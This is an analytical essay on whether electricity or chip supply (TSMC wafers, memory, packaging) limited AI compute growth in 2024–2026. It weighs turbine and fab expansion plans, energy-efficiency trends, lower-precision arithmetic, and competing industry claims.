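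TSMC's pricing may also weaken its reason to expand, because Nvidia and other customers receive much of the profit from a full fab, while TSMC would bear much of the loss from an empty one. The Dwarkesh Podcast calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could cover three years of TSMC's capital spending. Wei said TSMC wouldn't suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive it. TSMC still had plenty of reason to expand, since it earned a gross margin of 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026.

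### TSMC is now expanding faster than turbine makers

TSMC started slowly but is now investing more in capacity. It used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, but it broke with that practice for N3. It spent $101 billion on capital projects in the three years before 2026, and its 2026 budget is about 1.8 times the average for those years. It is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, and in July it announced another $100 billion for Arizona.

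Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is building or equipping about 20 fabs, compared with the usual four or five. Analysts expect its capital spending to reach about $75 billion in 2027. Chip output won't rise in proportion to this spending, because newer processes cost more per wafer and some of the fabs will do packaging. The packaging fabs matter too, because TSMC CEO C.C. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight it was limiting his customers' growth.

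Turbine makers had more modest plans at the end of 2025, according to Pandey and colleagues:

| Company | Plan |
|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Increase output to 24 GW a year without enlarging its factories |
| Siemens Energy | Increase output from about 20 to over 30 GW a year by 2028–2030 without enlarging its factories |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Increase output by 30% |
| Caterpillar | Make 2.5 times as many turbines and twice as many engines in 2030 as in 2024 |
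| Wärtsilä | Expand engine output in small steps |
| Bloom Energy | Reach 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026 |
| Boom Supersonic | Reach 2 GW of turbines a year by the end of 2028 |

Siemens Energy's plan implies growth of 8% to 14% a year, and Caterpillar's implies about 17% for turbines and 12% for engines. GE Vernova's output would only return to roughly its level before 2017. The new entrants have bolder plans, but Boom, known mainly for trying to build a supersonic airliner, has yet to prove it can make turbines in large numbers. The established companies may since have raised their targets, as TSMC did during 2026.

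### What can grow in one, three or ten years

Nobody can build a fab within a year, and few companies can get a new turbine that quickly. But the supply of both chips and power still grows, because earlier orders keep arriving. About half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, measured by power, were sold that year. Companies can quickly add only a limited amount beyond what suppliers have already planned, by renting turbines, buying used ones or outbidding phone makers for wafers.

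Over one to three years, one company can expand power more easily than chip production, since small turbines and engines arrive sooner than a new fab. This is less true for the whole industry. If Caterpillar reaches 2.5 times its recent average of 600 megawatts of turbines a year, it will make 1.5 gigawatts a year. Adding Bloom's and Boom's targets brings the total to 5.5 gigawatts. Because off-grid sites need spare generators, that could power about 4 gigawatts of data centers. TSMC's late-2025 rate of N3 production would be enough for 17 to 25 gigawatts of Rubin-class chips a year, depending on AI's share of the wafers.

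Most of the rest would have to come from the larger turbine makers, other engine makers, solar power or the grid. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together plan to make 54 gigawatts of turbines a year, but utilities around the world want those too. Powering 25 gigawatts of new data centers entirely with on-site turbines would take about 34 gigawatts of turbines a year, over 60% of what the two companies plan to make.

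The supply of chips can also grow over one to three years if chipmakers began the work earlier. TSMC's new N3 fabs in Tainan, Arizona and Japan should all start volume production in 2027 or 2028. A fab that TSMC starts planning now will open too late to help in that period, but new tools in an existing cleanroom could help. So the supply of chips over the next three years depends mostly on decisions TSMC and the memory makers have already made.

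Forecasting errors are therefore hard to correct. The Dwarkesh Podcast gives the example of companies that plan for AI spending to grow 30% a year for five years, then find they want 40%. By 2030 they would want to add 66 gigawatts of data centers in a year but would have planned for only about 46. To close the 20-gigawatt gap, they would need faster sources of power and enough chips.

Over five to ten years, suppliers can expand everything in the table, including fabs, reactors and transmission lines. A large gas plant isn't clearly faster to build than a fab, and a long transmission line may take longer than either. Power is faster to expand than chip production mainly when small generators can supply enough of it. For larger amounts, the limit depends on which suppliers start building early enough, and TSMC seems more willing to do so than most turbine makers.

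### Do longer lead times slow AI down?

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that lead times would soon slow the growth of AI compute. An AI company can rent a few GPUs almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. Building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the industry would need new fabs, which take four to five years to build. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time.

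Epoch AI also expects investors to increase spending in steps, because they want to see whether one investment pays off before making a much larger one. It estimates that OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars of compute around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to get there around 2035.

A simple calculation gives about the same delay. Suppose every 2.2-fold increase is a separate step that would take one year without longer lead times. Each step adds log₁₀(2.2), or 0.34 years, to the lead time. The first step is 0.34 years late, the second takes 0.68 years longer than normal, and so on:

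0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 5.1 years

Five steps raise $15 billion to about $770 billion, close to a trillion. The delay depends heavily on how much each tenfold increase adds to the lead time. Epoch AI says each increase could plausibly add only four months, which would shorten the delay to 1.7 years.

The timeline also depends on whether investors wait for one step to finish before starting the next. If they order several steps at once, the delays overlap. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion, which is 1.8 tenfold increases, then adds 1.8 years to the lead time, and the trillion dollars of compute arrives around 2032 instead of 2035. TSMC is already building many fabs at once, which suggests that at least some investors aren't waiting. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies could shorten lead times by spending more upfront or applying for permits before they have funding.

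Growth in AI compute has not clearly slowed since the article appeared. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, but most of that fall came before the article. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Rubin chips ship in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The lower figure could be an early sign of slowing, or the two sources may measure compute differently.

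Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record for electric power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to its *AI data centers*.

These figures don't yet disprove the argument. In the calculation above, the first step takes 1.34 years instead of one, so spending growth would at first fall only from 2.2-fold to about 1.8-fold a year. That slowdown would be hard to see in data on computing power, because a dollar buys more of it every year.

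## How does computation per watt move the limit?

The record for computing power at a single site grows faster than the record for electric power because newer chips do more computation per watt. That helps a company short of power. But newer chips also do more computation per wafer, which on its own raises the power each wafer's chips draw. The limit moves toward power if computation per wafer improves faster than computation per watt, and toward chips if it improves more slowly.

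The power that a year's new chips need is

power need = wafers × computation per wafer ÷ computation per watt

Computation per wafer is the number of operations per second that all the accelerators made from one wafer can do together. Computation per watt, or energy efficiency, is the number of operations per second they do for each watt they draw. Dividing computation per wafer by computation per watt gives watts per wafer.

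NVIDIA's figures for its 100-megawatt site work out to 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for each Rubin GPU. At the 6.4 GPUs per N3 wafer that Chiam and colleagues' figures imply, a wafer provides 112 quadrillion. If the chips do 6.2 trillion operations per second for each watt of facility power, a million wafers need 18 gigawatts:

1,000,000 × 112 quadrillion ÷ 6.2 trillion ≈ 18 billion watts

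That is 18 kilowatts per wafer, which matches Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. At the more cautious estimate of 200,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt, the same wafers would need 32 gigawatts. If memory is the scarce component, the formula also works with HBM stacks in place of wafers.

From one year to the next, the growth rates roughly add up:

growth in power need ≈ growth in wafers + growth in computation per wafer − growth in computation per watt

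Suppose this year's chips need 15 gigawatts and builders energize exactly 15. After this year, wafers for AI grow 30% a year, while computation per watt and the amount of new power builders energize annually each grow 40% a year. The table shows the third year for two rates of progress in computation per wafer.

| Growth in computation per wafer | Growth in power need | Power that year's chips need | New power that year | Limit |
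|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 33 GW | 41 GW | Chips |
| 60% | 49% | 49 GW | 41 GW | Power |

If computation per wafer grows 40% a year, as fast as computation per watt, watts per wafer stay constant and the limit depends only on whether wafers or megawatts grow faster. If it grows 60% a year, watts per wafer rise 14% a year and power becomes the limit. Companies still get 25% more new compute that year than they would at 40%, because they can run 41 gigawatts of equally efficient chips instead of 33.

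### How fast efficiency improves

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading accelerators in 16-bit operations doubled every two years. That estimate rests on only nine widely used chips and has a confidence interval of 30% to 60% a year, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* used a larger sample of GPUs and found a doubling every three years, or 26% a year. EPRI considers the 26% estimate statistically firmer but says the 40% estimate may better represent the chips that AI companies buy.

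Data on whole systems give similar rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading machines' performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year. Their power demand doubled every year, so computation per watt grew about 26% a year.

Epoch AI's records for single sites, which grow 3.28-fold a year in computing power and 2.30-fold in electric power, imply a faster gain:

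3.28 ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.43

But the 43% largely reflects Epoch AI's assumptions about chips, because for most sites it estimates computing power by multiplying power capacity by the efficiency of the chips that the owner mostly uses. The compute record also has only ten past observations. When Epoch AI varied its data at random within their likely errors, the growth in computing power ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Dividing these rates by 2.30 gives anything from no efficiency gain to more than a doubling a year.

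### Watts per wafer

The power ratings of Nvidia's GPUs show more directly how watts per wafer have changed. The dies in the table below are all close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so a wafer holds a similar number of each. EPRI gives the ratings of the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives the rating of Blackwell Ultra, a later version, and Rubin's rating before its reported increase.

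| GPU | Power per GPU | Dies | Power per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1 | 700 W |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2 | 500 W |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | 2 | 700 W |
| Rubin, original rating | 1,800 W | 2 | 900 W |
| Rubin, reported new rating | 2,300 W | 2 | 1,150 W |

The B200 moved the limit toward chips, because each of its dies draws 29% less power than an H100 die. The B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, but it has twice as many dies, so each die is only about 14% faster. Rubin moved the limit back toward power, because each of its dies draws about twice as much as a B200 die. Over the almost four years from the H100 to Rubin, watts per die rose by roughly 6% to 13% a year.

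CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* explains why fitting more transistors on a wafer has tended to raise its power draw since the mid-2000s. For decades before that, smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, so engineers could pack more of them into a chip without making it much hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down when lower voltages began to cause leaking current and errors.

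Better yields also raise watts per wafer, because 60% more working dies need 60% more power, although no chip has become less efficient.

### Lower precision

Much of the recent progress in computation per watt comes from lower precision, or storing each number in fewer bits. A circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers needs far fewer transistors than one for 16-bit numbers, so a chip can do more operations with the same silicon and power.

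The next table separates the two kinds of progress. It gives trillions of operations per second per watt of GPU power, using Epoch AI's figures for the H100 and Nvidia's for Rubin. The ranges cover Rubin's two power ratings.

| Precision | H100 | Rubin | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 1.4 | 1.7–2.2 | 1.2–1.6× | 6–12% |
| 8-bit on both | 2.8 | 7.6–9.7 | 2.7–3.4× | 28–36% |
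| 8-bit on H100, 4-bit on Rubin | 2.8 | 15–19 | 5.4–6.9× | 52–62% |

At 16 bits, Rubin falls far short of the 40% trend and is no more efficient than the B200. At 8 bits it comes close to the trend, but it exceeds the trend only if users also switch to 4 bits. Nvidia seems to have devoted most of the new silicon to low-precision arithmetic.

According to Google's *Ironwood*, the seventh-generation TPU of that name has twice the performance per watt of the sixth. Google claims another doubling for the eighth generation, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. StorageReview puts a full cluster of the training version, TPU 8t, at nearly three times the computing power of an Ironwood cluster. But the new figure is for 4-bit operations, which Ironwood can't do natively, as SemiAnalysis points out. If TPU 8t is twice as fast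 at 4 bits as at 8, the gain at equal precision is less than 1.5-fold. If Google's claim about performance per watt also compares 4 bits with 8, lower precision could account for the entire doubling.

SemiAnalysis finds that models running at 4-bit precision on Nvidia GPUs give worse results than at 8-bit. EPRI doubts that training at 8 bits instead of 16 would double efficiency in practice, although the specifications suggest it would.

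Vendors claim even larger efficiency gains on completed tasks. Nvidia says an eight-GPU Rubin server produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a B200 server when running one model, Kimi K2 Thinking. EPRI notes that Nvidia claimed the B200 was 25 times as efficient as the H100 on certain tasks, while peak efficiency rose only about 60%. Faster memory, better networking and software can explain part of the gaps between claimed and peak gains, but vendors also choose which tasks to measure.

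None of this changes the power that a year's wafers need. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, for example, might double both computation per wafer and computation per watt, and the two effects cancel out in the formula. Users would then get twice the computation from the same wafers and the same gigawatts, whichever is scarcer.

### What operators do when power is short

A company with more chips than power can cap the power of each chip. A circuit's switching power is proportional to V²f, where V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. A higher clock speed needs a higher voltage, so over part of a chip's range, switching power rises with roughly the cube of the clock speed. In that range, cutting switching power by 20% lowers the speed by only about 7%, since 0.8^(1/3) is about 0.93.

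The real gain is smaller, because memory, networking and leaking current use power that doesn't fall with clock speed. Take the earlier example of chips that could use 10 gigawatts but have only 8. If 40% of their power use at full speed is fixed, they can run at 87% of that speed and do as much work as 8.7 gigawatts of chips at full speed, compared with 8 if the surplus chips stay in storage.

Operators can also undervolt a chip, which means lowering its voltage without lowering its clock speed. This saves power but uses up the safety margin that prevents errors.

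Nvidia has built this choice into Rubin. Hashrate Index lists two power settings for a 72-GPU rack, about 230 kilowatts (Max P) and 190 kilowatts (Max Q). With 100 megawatts for racks, an operator could run 434 of them at the higher setting or 526 at the lower one. The lower setting gives more total computing if each rack loses less than 17% of its speed, but the operator has to buy 21% more racks. Since chips cost far more than power, the lower setting makes sense mainly when more power isn't available or when the chips are already in storage.

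Even at the lower setting, racks for the 40,000 Rubin GPUs in Nvidia's 100-megawatt site would draw 106 megawatts, not counting cooling. Nvidia must therefore be limiting the racks' power further or assuming that they never all peak at the same time.

Data centers can also get more computing per watt by cutting overhead. About 30% of the power entering them doesn't go to AI, according to an Nvidia estimate in the Los Angeles Times. A study by Nvidia and Vertiv found that liquid cooling can raise a data center's energy efficiency by 15%. Gartner analyst Tony Harvey says that power distribution causes about a third of the losses and that supplying racks with 800-volt direct current could nearly eliminate that share. But even removing all 30% would give only 43% more computing per watt, about as much as one good year of chip progress.

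The largest gain comes from replacing old chips. A gigawatt of facility power can run about 575,000 H100s, which do 1.1 sextillion (10²¹) 8-bit operations per second. The same gigawatt can run 200,000 Rubin GPUs, which do 3.5 sextillion. Replacing the H100s with Rubins triples 8-bit computing power without a new grid connection, but raises 16-bit computing power by only about 40%. The replacement is possible only if the building can support the newer racks.

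### What operators do when chips are short

If chips are the limit, replacing ones that still work wastes computing power. The 200,000 Rubin GPUs would add 3.5 sextillion operations per second in a new data center, but only 2.4 sextillion if they replaced working H100s. A company that has powered space for the new chips should therefore keep the old ones running.

Old chips are cheap to run. An H100 and its share of the data center use 1.7 kilowatts, which costs about $900 a year, or 10 cents an hour, at $60 per megawatt-hour. If powered space is plentiful, the owner should keep the H100 as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

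If power is scarce, running an H100 takes 1.7 kilowatts that new chips could use. At the earlier annual figures of $12 billion in revenue and $10 billion in hardware costs per gigawatt, that power is worth about $3,400 a year to someone who buys new chips. The H100 then has to earn nearly 40 cents an hour to be worth running. A power shortage can therefore lead owners to retire chips that they would keep running at ordinary electricity prices. Bitcoin miners face the same choice with old machines.

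Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI opened in 2024, is an example of older hardware staying in use. Epoch AI's records for May 2026 show it running, with computing power equal to about 280,000 H100s and Anthropic as its user. This is consistent with a chip shortage but doesn't prove one, since companies may keep two-year-old chips in any market where computing sells at a good price.

Companies can also make new chips with older processes, which avoids the shortages of N3 wafers and EUV tools, but these chips need more power for the same work. If they do half as much computation per watt, matching one gigawatt of modern chips takes two gigawatts. The second gigawatt costs about $526 million a year in electricity plus roughly $1 billion for the building. That is affordable if a gigawatt of modern compute earns $12 billion, but it is possible only where another gigawatt of power is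 available. CSIS says that countries cut off from the best chips can train models on larger clusters of weaker ones, which use more power. Huawei's chips are the main example.

### Why total power use keeps rising

Efficiency reduces power use only if it grows faster than computation. In EPRI's example for the largest training runs, computation grows 4-fold a year, runs last 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient:

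4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.27

The power needed for a training run therefore more than doubles each year. Without better chips it would more than triple.

Some economists argue that greater efficiency leads to more use because it makes a service cheaper. This is called the rebound effect. When use grows so much that total energy consumption rises, the effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in the 19th century.

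The saving on electricity is too small to increase AI's total power use. Electricity is about 5% of the cost of compute, so 40% more computation per watt lowers the total cost by only 1.4%. Total power use would rise only if that saving led customers to buy over 40% more compute.

But a new generation of chips usually costs less per operation too. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, which lowers the price of an operation by 23%. That price cut would raise total power use if each 1% drop in price increased purchases by more than about 1.3% (a price elasticity above 1.3). Demand for AI may well respond that strongly, but its rapid growth doesn't prove it, because AI models also became more useful over the same years.

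The evidence from software improvements is similarly ambiguous. EPRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by two-thirds every year, yet total training computation kept growing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that drew attention for its low training costs, and every large American cloud company then announced higher AI investment for the year. They were already expanding, so DeepSeek's efficiency may have had little effect on those plans. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Companies kept adding computing capacity even as each unit of it did about 77% more work.

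The rebound also depends on whether power, chips or demand is the limit. If power is the limit, companies use every available watt, so better efficiency gives them more compute but doesn't change power use. If chips are the limit, a chip that draws less power for the same work reduces total power use, at least until more chips arrive. Efficiency also reduces power use if customers have all the computing they want. A May 2026 article in Epoch AI's collection suggests that the industry was far from that point, since demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

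### Does AI now scale with power and efficiency?

In a CSIS paper, Maryam Cope argues that AI capability now depends on available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, from chips to software. She calls this "Watt's Law" and says it is a rule of thumb, not a law of physics. She also makes the stronger claim that power, not silicon, now limits how quickly companies can deploy new AI compute.

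The amount of computation equals the power the chips draw multiplied by their computation per watt. It also equals the number of wafers in use multiplied by the computation per wafer. Both equations are true by definition, so neither can show which input is the limit.

The claim is informative only if it refers to available power rather than power in use, and then it is wrong whenever there are too few chips to use that power. For example, with 10 gigawatts available but only enough chips to use 8, Watt's Law would overestimate compute by 25%.

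In 2026, TSMC was turning down orders for N3 wafers and memory makers had sold out. As long as these shortages limited the number of finished accelerators, a company that got more power would mostly have filled it with chips that would otherwise have gone to another company. Tokens per wafer, or per gigabyte of HBM, would then have been a better measure of progress than tokens per joule, which CSIS recommends.

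CSIS's strongest evidence is ASML's 2024 statement that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability". But this was a warning about what would happen if the industry didn't improve costs and efficiency, and ASML sells the machines that make more efficient chips. Watt's Law is more useful for describing a company that already has its chips and is waiting for power.

### How much further efficiency can go

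EPRI says that computers have become 30% to 55% more energy-efficient every year since 1950 and that theoretical limits won't constrain further gains for at least another decade. If efficiency improved by 26% a year for ten more years, chips would become 10 times as efficient. At 40% a year, they would become 29 times as efficient.

Chips are far from the ultimate physical limit on energy efficiency. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while Rubin uses roughly 10⁻¹³ joules for an 8-bit operation, tens of millions of times as much. But each operation involves many bits, and moving data along wires also takes energy, so ordinary silicon will stop improving long before it reaches that limit.

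Chip designers have less room left to lower precision. They have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit per number. If models don't work well at such low precision, further gains will have to come from better transistors, shorter wires and chip designs that move less data. Rubin's small gain at 16 bits suggests that those improvements are harder to get.

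## Did power overtake chips between 2024 and 2026?

Power probably did not overtake chips as the main limit on AI compute worldwide. It limited some companies and kept others from building larger sites, but chips seem to have held back total compute more for most of the period. Claims that power had overtaken chips were usually about one company, one country or a future year, and most of the people who made them had a commercial interest in the answer.

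### The claims for power

As early as March 2024, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) of SemiAnalysis wrote in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* that a lack of data-center capacity was heavily limiting new AI clusters. They mainly meant a lack of buildings that could power and cool dense racks. Most colocation data centers, which rent space to other companies, could support only about 12 kilowatts per rack, and a single server with eight H100s draws about 10. They expected the shortage to hit companies that had failed to build ahead. Their estimates came from data on more than 3,500 North American data centers, and SemiAnalysis sells such data.

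Patel and colleagues also thought chips were a limit. They estimated that the world's AI compute was growing 50% to 60% a quarter, and said that packaging and high-bandwidth memory weren't expanding fast enough for much faster growth. They were correcting Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, who had told a Bosch conference that AI compute was growing tenfold every six months. Their estimate works out to about 2.3- to 2.6-fold over the same period. Musk predicted a shortage of electrical transformers, followed in 2025 by too little electricity to run all the chips.

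Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was more cautious on the Dwarkesh Podcast on April 18, 2024. He said the GPU shortage was easing and that companies would run into energy constraints before further investment stopped being worthwhile. He was thinking mainly of single sites that would draw 300 megawatts to a gigawatt, when a big data center drew perhaps 150 megawatts. He also said Meta would probably already be building bigger clusters if it could get the energy. DatacenterDynamics reported this as confirmation that energy had become the largest bottleneck to building AI data centers, although Zuckerberg had only forecast a constraint on the industry and described Meta's own situation.

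Meta's problem was partly its own doing. Patel and colleagues considered its data centers the worst designed for dense racks of any hyperscaler's, and Meta had halted projects so it could redesign them. Zuckerberg complained that energy permits were heavily regulated, but Meta would gain from looser rules.

The best evidence that power was the limit came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in November 2025. When the host of the BG2 podcast asked him about Nvidia's Jensen Huang's prediction that there would be no compute surplus for two or three years, Nadella replied that his problem was power. According to PC Gamer, he said Microsoft had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and other services ready for servers. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* describes a shortage of data centers with enough power and water.

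Nadella was admitting to an expensive problem his own company already had, which makes him more believable than someone forecasting a shortage for others. But he was speaking only about Microsoft, and a company can run out of warm shells because builders are late, even if the utility has plenty of electricity. Microsoft also had a reason to blame power, since investors might otherwise have taken unused chips to mean it had bought too many.

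In January 2026, Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "maybe even later this year" the industry would produce more chips than it could turn on, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Forum's transcript shows that he made an exception for China, where electricity supply is growing quickly. A power shortage on the ground would help him sell solar power and AI satellites. He also said that SpaceX and Tesla were each working toward 100 gigawatts of solar power a year in the United States, and that SpaceX would launch solar-powered AI satellites within a few years.

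Musk argued that chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply outside China grew by about 4% a year at most. But electricity supply started out much larger than the chips' demand for it. He put average American electricity use at 500 gigawatts, and 4% of that is 20 gigawatts. All the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025 would draw about 15 gigawatts. If sales doubled in 2026, the new chips would draw 30 gigawatts, more than the growth in American supply, though many of them would go to other countries. Musk's forecast was therefore plausible, but it doesn't follow from the growth rates alone.

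### The claims for chips

TSMC's C.C. Wei had given the opposite answer a week before Musk spoke. On the company's January 15 earnings call, Citigroup analyst Laura Chen asked how TSMC took the supply of electricity for data centers into account. Wei said he had asked one of his customers' customers, apparently a cloud company, the same question. It told him that it had started working on its power supply five or six years earlier, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", and that he should ignore everything else until he had solved that (TSMC, 2026).

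Wei was passing on the view of a company that wanted more chips. If TSMC builds too many fabs, cloud companies get cheaper chips and TSMC pays for the empty fabs. It also seems unlikely that anyone in 2020 or 2021 had planned for the demand that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

But Wei had good reason to check what he heard, because TSMC was about to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in a single year. He said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real, and he had spent three or four months talking to customers and cloud companies. TSMC had also looked at the supply of turbines, nuclear plants, racks and cooling systems, and he said everything was fine so far. Wei did have an interest in reassuring investors about the spending.

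Wei said he had talked to all the cloud companies, presumably including Microsoft, in roughly the same months that Nadella was complaining about power. Both accounts can be true because they concern chips needed at different times. Nadella already had his chips and was waiting for buildings, while the cloud companies were asking Wei for chips to install later. They also had little reason to tell TSMC about any chips they had in storage.

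In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the industry was now "firmly in the silicon shortage phase" and that the biggest cloud companies would spend even more if they could get the silicon. Two years earlier, SemiAnalysis had said data centers were the constraint. The firm sells research on both chips and data centers, so its business doesn't obviously explain the change of view.

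### Empty buildings and waiting chips

Santa Clara, California, became the best-known example of a power shortage. *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) describes two buildings there, each designed for 48 megawatts. Digital Realty applied to build one in 2019, and Stack Infrastructure sought approval for the other in 2021. Both stood vacant in November 2025 because the city's utility couldn't yet supply them fully. The utility's $450 million upgrade should be finished in 2028.

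The two buildings show a shortage of power in Santa Clara, but they would add less than half a percent to the roughly 30 gigawatts that AI chips needed at the end of 2025. They were meant mostly for local cloud customers who pay extra for fast responses, and AI companies can build their largest data centers elsewhere. Stack was advertising 12 megawatts for immediate lease, so some power was available.

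The empty buildings also cost much less than idle chips would. Digital Realty spends about $13.3 million per megawatt on an average American data center, and the bare shell makes up 20% to 25% of that. At those rates, a 48-megawatt shell costs $130 million to $160 million, and the finished data center would cost about $640 million without chips. A Digital Realty spokesman told Gittelsohn and Ma that the company is sometimes a little early but doesn't want to be late.

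Data centers faced long waits for power elsewhere too. Dominion, the utility for northern Virginia, said in 2024 that connecting a large data center would take one to three years longer than before, and up to seven years in some cases. Amazon complained that a utility in Oregon had denied it enough power for four data centers. Power was therefore delaying projects in several important markets, but the chips meant for those projects did not necessarily sit unused, because a company that knows about a delay can send its chips to another site or order them later.

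The unused chips Nadella described are more direct evidence, but some chips are always waiting to be installed. Microsoft added about 2 gigawatts of data-center capacity in a recent twelve-month period. If all of it was for AI and each chip took three months to install, half a gigawatt of chips, or about 170,000 GB200 GPUs, would be waiting at any time even if every project ran on schedule. Nadella was presumably talking about more than this, but we can't tell how much more without knowing how many chips were unused and for how long.

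Chips can sit in storage because the utility hasn't connected a finished building, because cooling equipment arrived late, or because a company receives its chips in one large delivery and installs them hall by hall. More electricity would help only in the first case. Nadella blamed the difficulty of finishing buildings quickly enough near a source of power, which is both a construction problem and an electricity problem.

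### Pipelines, leases and capacity prices

Large figures for assets not yet in service can also be mistaken for evidence of delay. *'A bend in the trajectory'* (Munis, 2026) cites a Moody's analysis showing that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed $969 billion, including $662 billion for data-center leases that hadn't started. Such leases normally start when the landlord hands over the space, so the $662 billion figure would be large even if every building were on time, because the companies had ordered so much. Repeatedly postponed start dates would be better evidence of delay.

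Munis also reports a slowdown in new projects. According to Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, American developers added 25 gigawatts to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter. Ben Hertz-Shargel, an analyst at the firm, said utilities couldn't build grid and generating capacity fast enough.

But developers already had plans for 241 gigawatts, and about a third of the projects were under active development. If those projects were of average size, they totaled about 80 gigawatts, more than five times the power needed by all the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025. So a drop in new plans in late 2025 would have had little effect on what opened in 2026. Hertz-Shargel expected that many of the planned projects would never be built.

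The cost of PJM's capacity auction jumped to $14.7 billion in 2025. This is better evidence, because buyers have to pay that amount, and it suggests that PJM expected to have too few power plants at peak hours. But the cost partly reflects PJM's disputed demand forecast, and it doesn't show whether power can be delivered to individual sites.

The price is also too low to deter AI companies. At $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue per gigawatt, 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts of AI compute would earn as much in a year as the auction costs for the entire region. The danger for these companies is that the plants won't be built in time, whatever the price.

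### Rents, memory prices and refused orders

The evidence for a chip shortage has gaps too. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that GPU rental prices kept rising, even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. SemiAnalysis had asked every specialist AI cloud provider it knew for a small cluster and found everything booked.

Rising chip rents are strong evidence against weak demand, but a shortage of either chips or power could cause them. Old chips could also stay in use under either shortage. By the earlier estimate, an H100 needs to earn only about 40 cents an hour to justify using scarce power, so owners will keep running one that rents for much more than that, whichever input is short.

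Memory prices are more informative, because memory is sold separately from electricity. The price of ordinary memory roughly tripled by March 2026, and SK Hynix's average price rose by more than another 25% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that expected to leave accelerators in storage for lack of power would have had less reason to pay so much for memory. Still, buyers order ahead, so prices partly reflect how much power they expect to have later. If buyers were too optimistic, memory could be expensive even while finished accelerators sat unused.

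The third sign is that chipmakers were turning buyers away. According to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, capacity for both AI wafers and packaging was "very tight." Nadella made his remark only weeks later, so other companies evidently wanted more chips while Microsoft was struggling to install the ones it had. Buyers who fear rationing may order more than they need, but TSMC inspects data-center construction to guard against that.

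All three signs fit a chip shortage, but the clearest evidence would be powered data centers sitting empty for lack of chips. Powered space seems to have been scarce too. According to CBRE, a real estate broker, tenants had already committed to 74.3% of the data-center capacity under construction in the United States (Gittelsohn and Ma). If chips had been the only limit, landlords should have had more trouble filling their buildings. It is more likely that chips and powered space were both scarce, and that companies timed their buildings to match the chips they expected to receive.

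### Was half of the capacity due in 2026 delayed?

In April 2026, Bloomberg published an article about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. It used data from Sightline Climate, a research firm that expected about 12 gigawatts of data centers to open in the United States in 2026 but found only about 5 gigawatts under construction. Builders hadn't started the other 7 gigawatts, or 58%. Within days, other outlets reported that half of the country's planned data centers faced delay or cancellation.

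The figure spread beyond the technology press. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who cited "only about 5 gigawatts" and blamed a shortage of transformers.

SemiAnalysis replied in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), which said that Sightline's list left out many data centers that companies were building. It also said that most of the missing 7 gigawatts was early proposals that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026.

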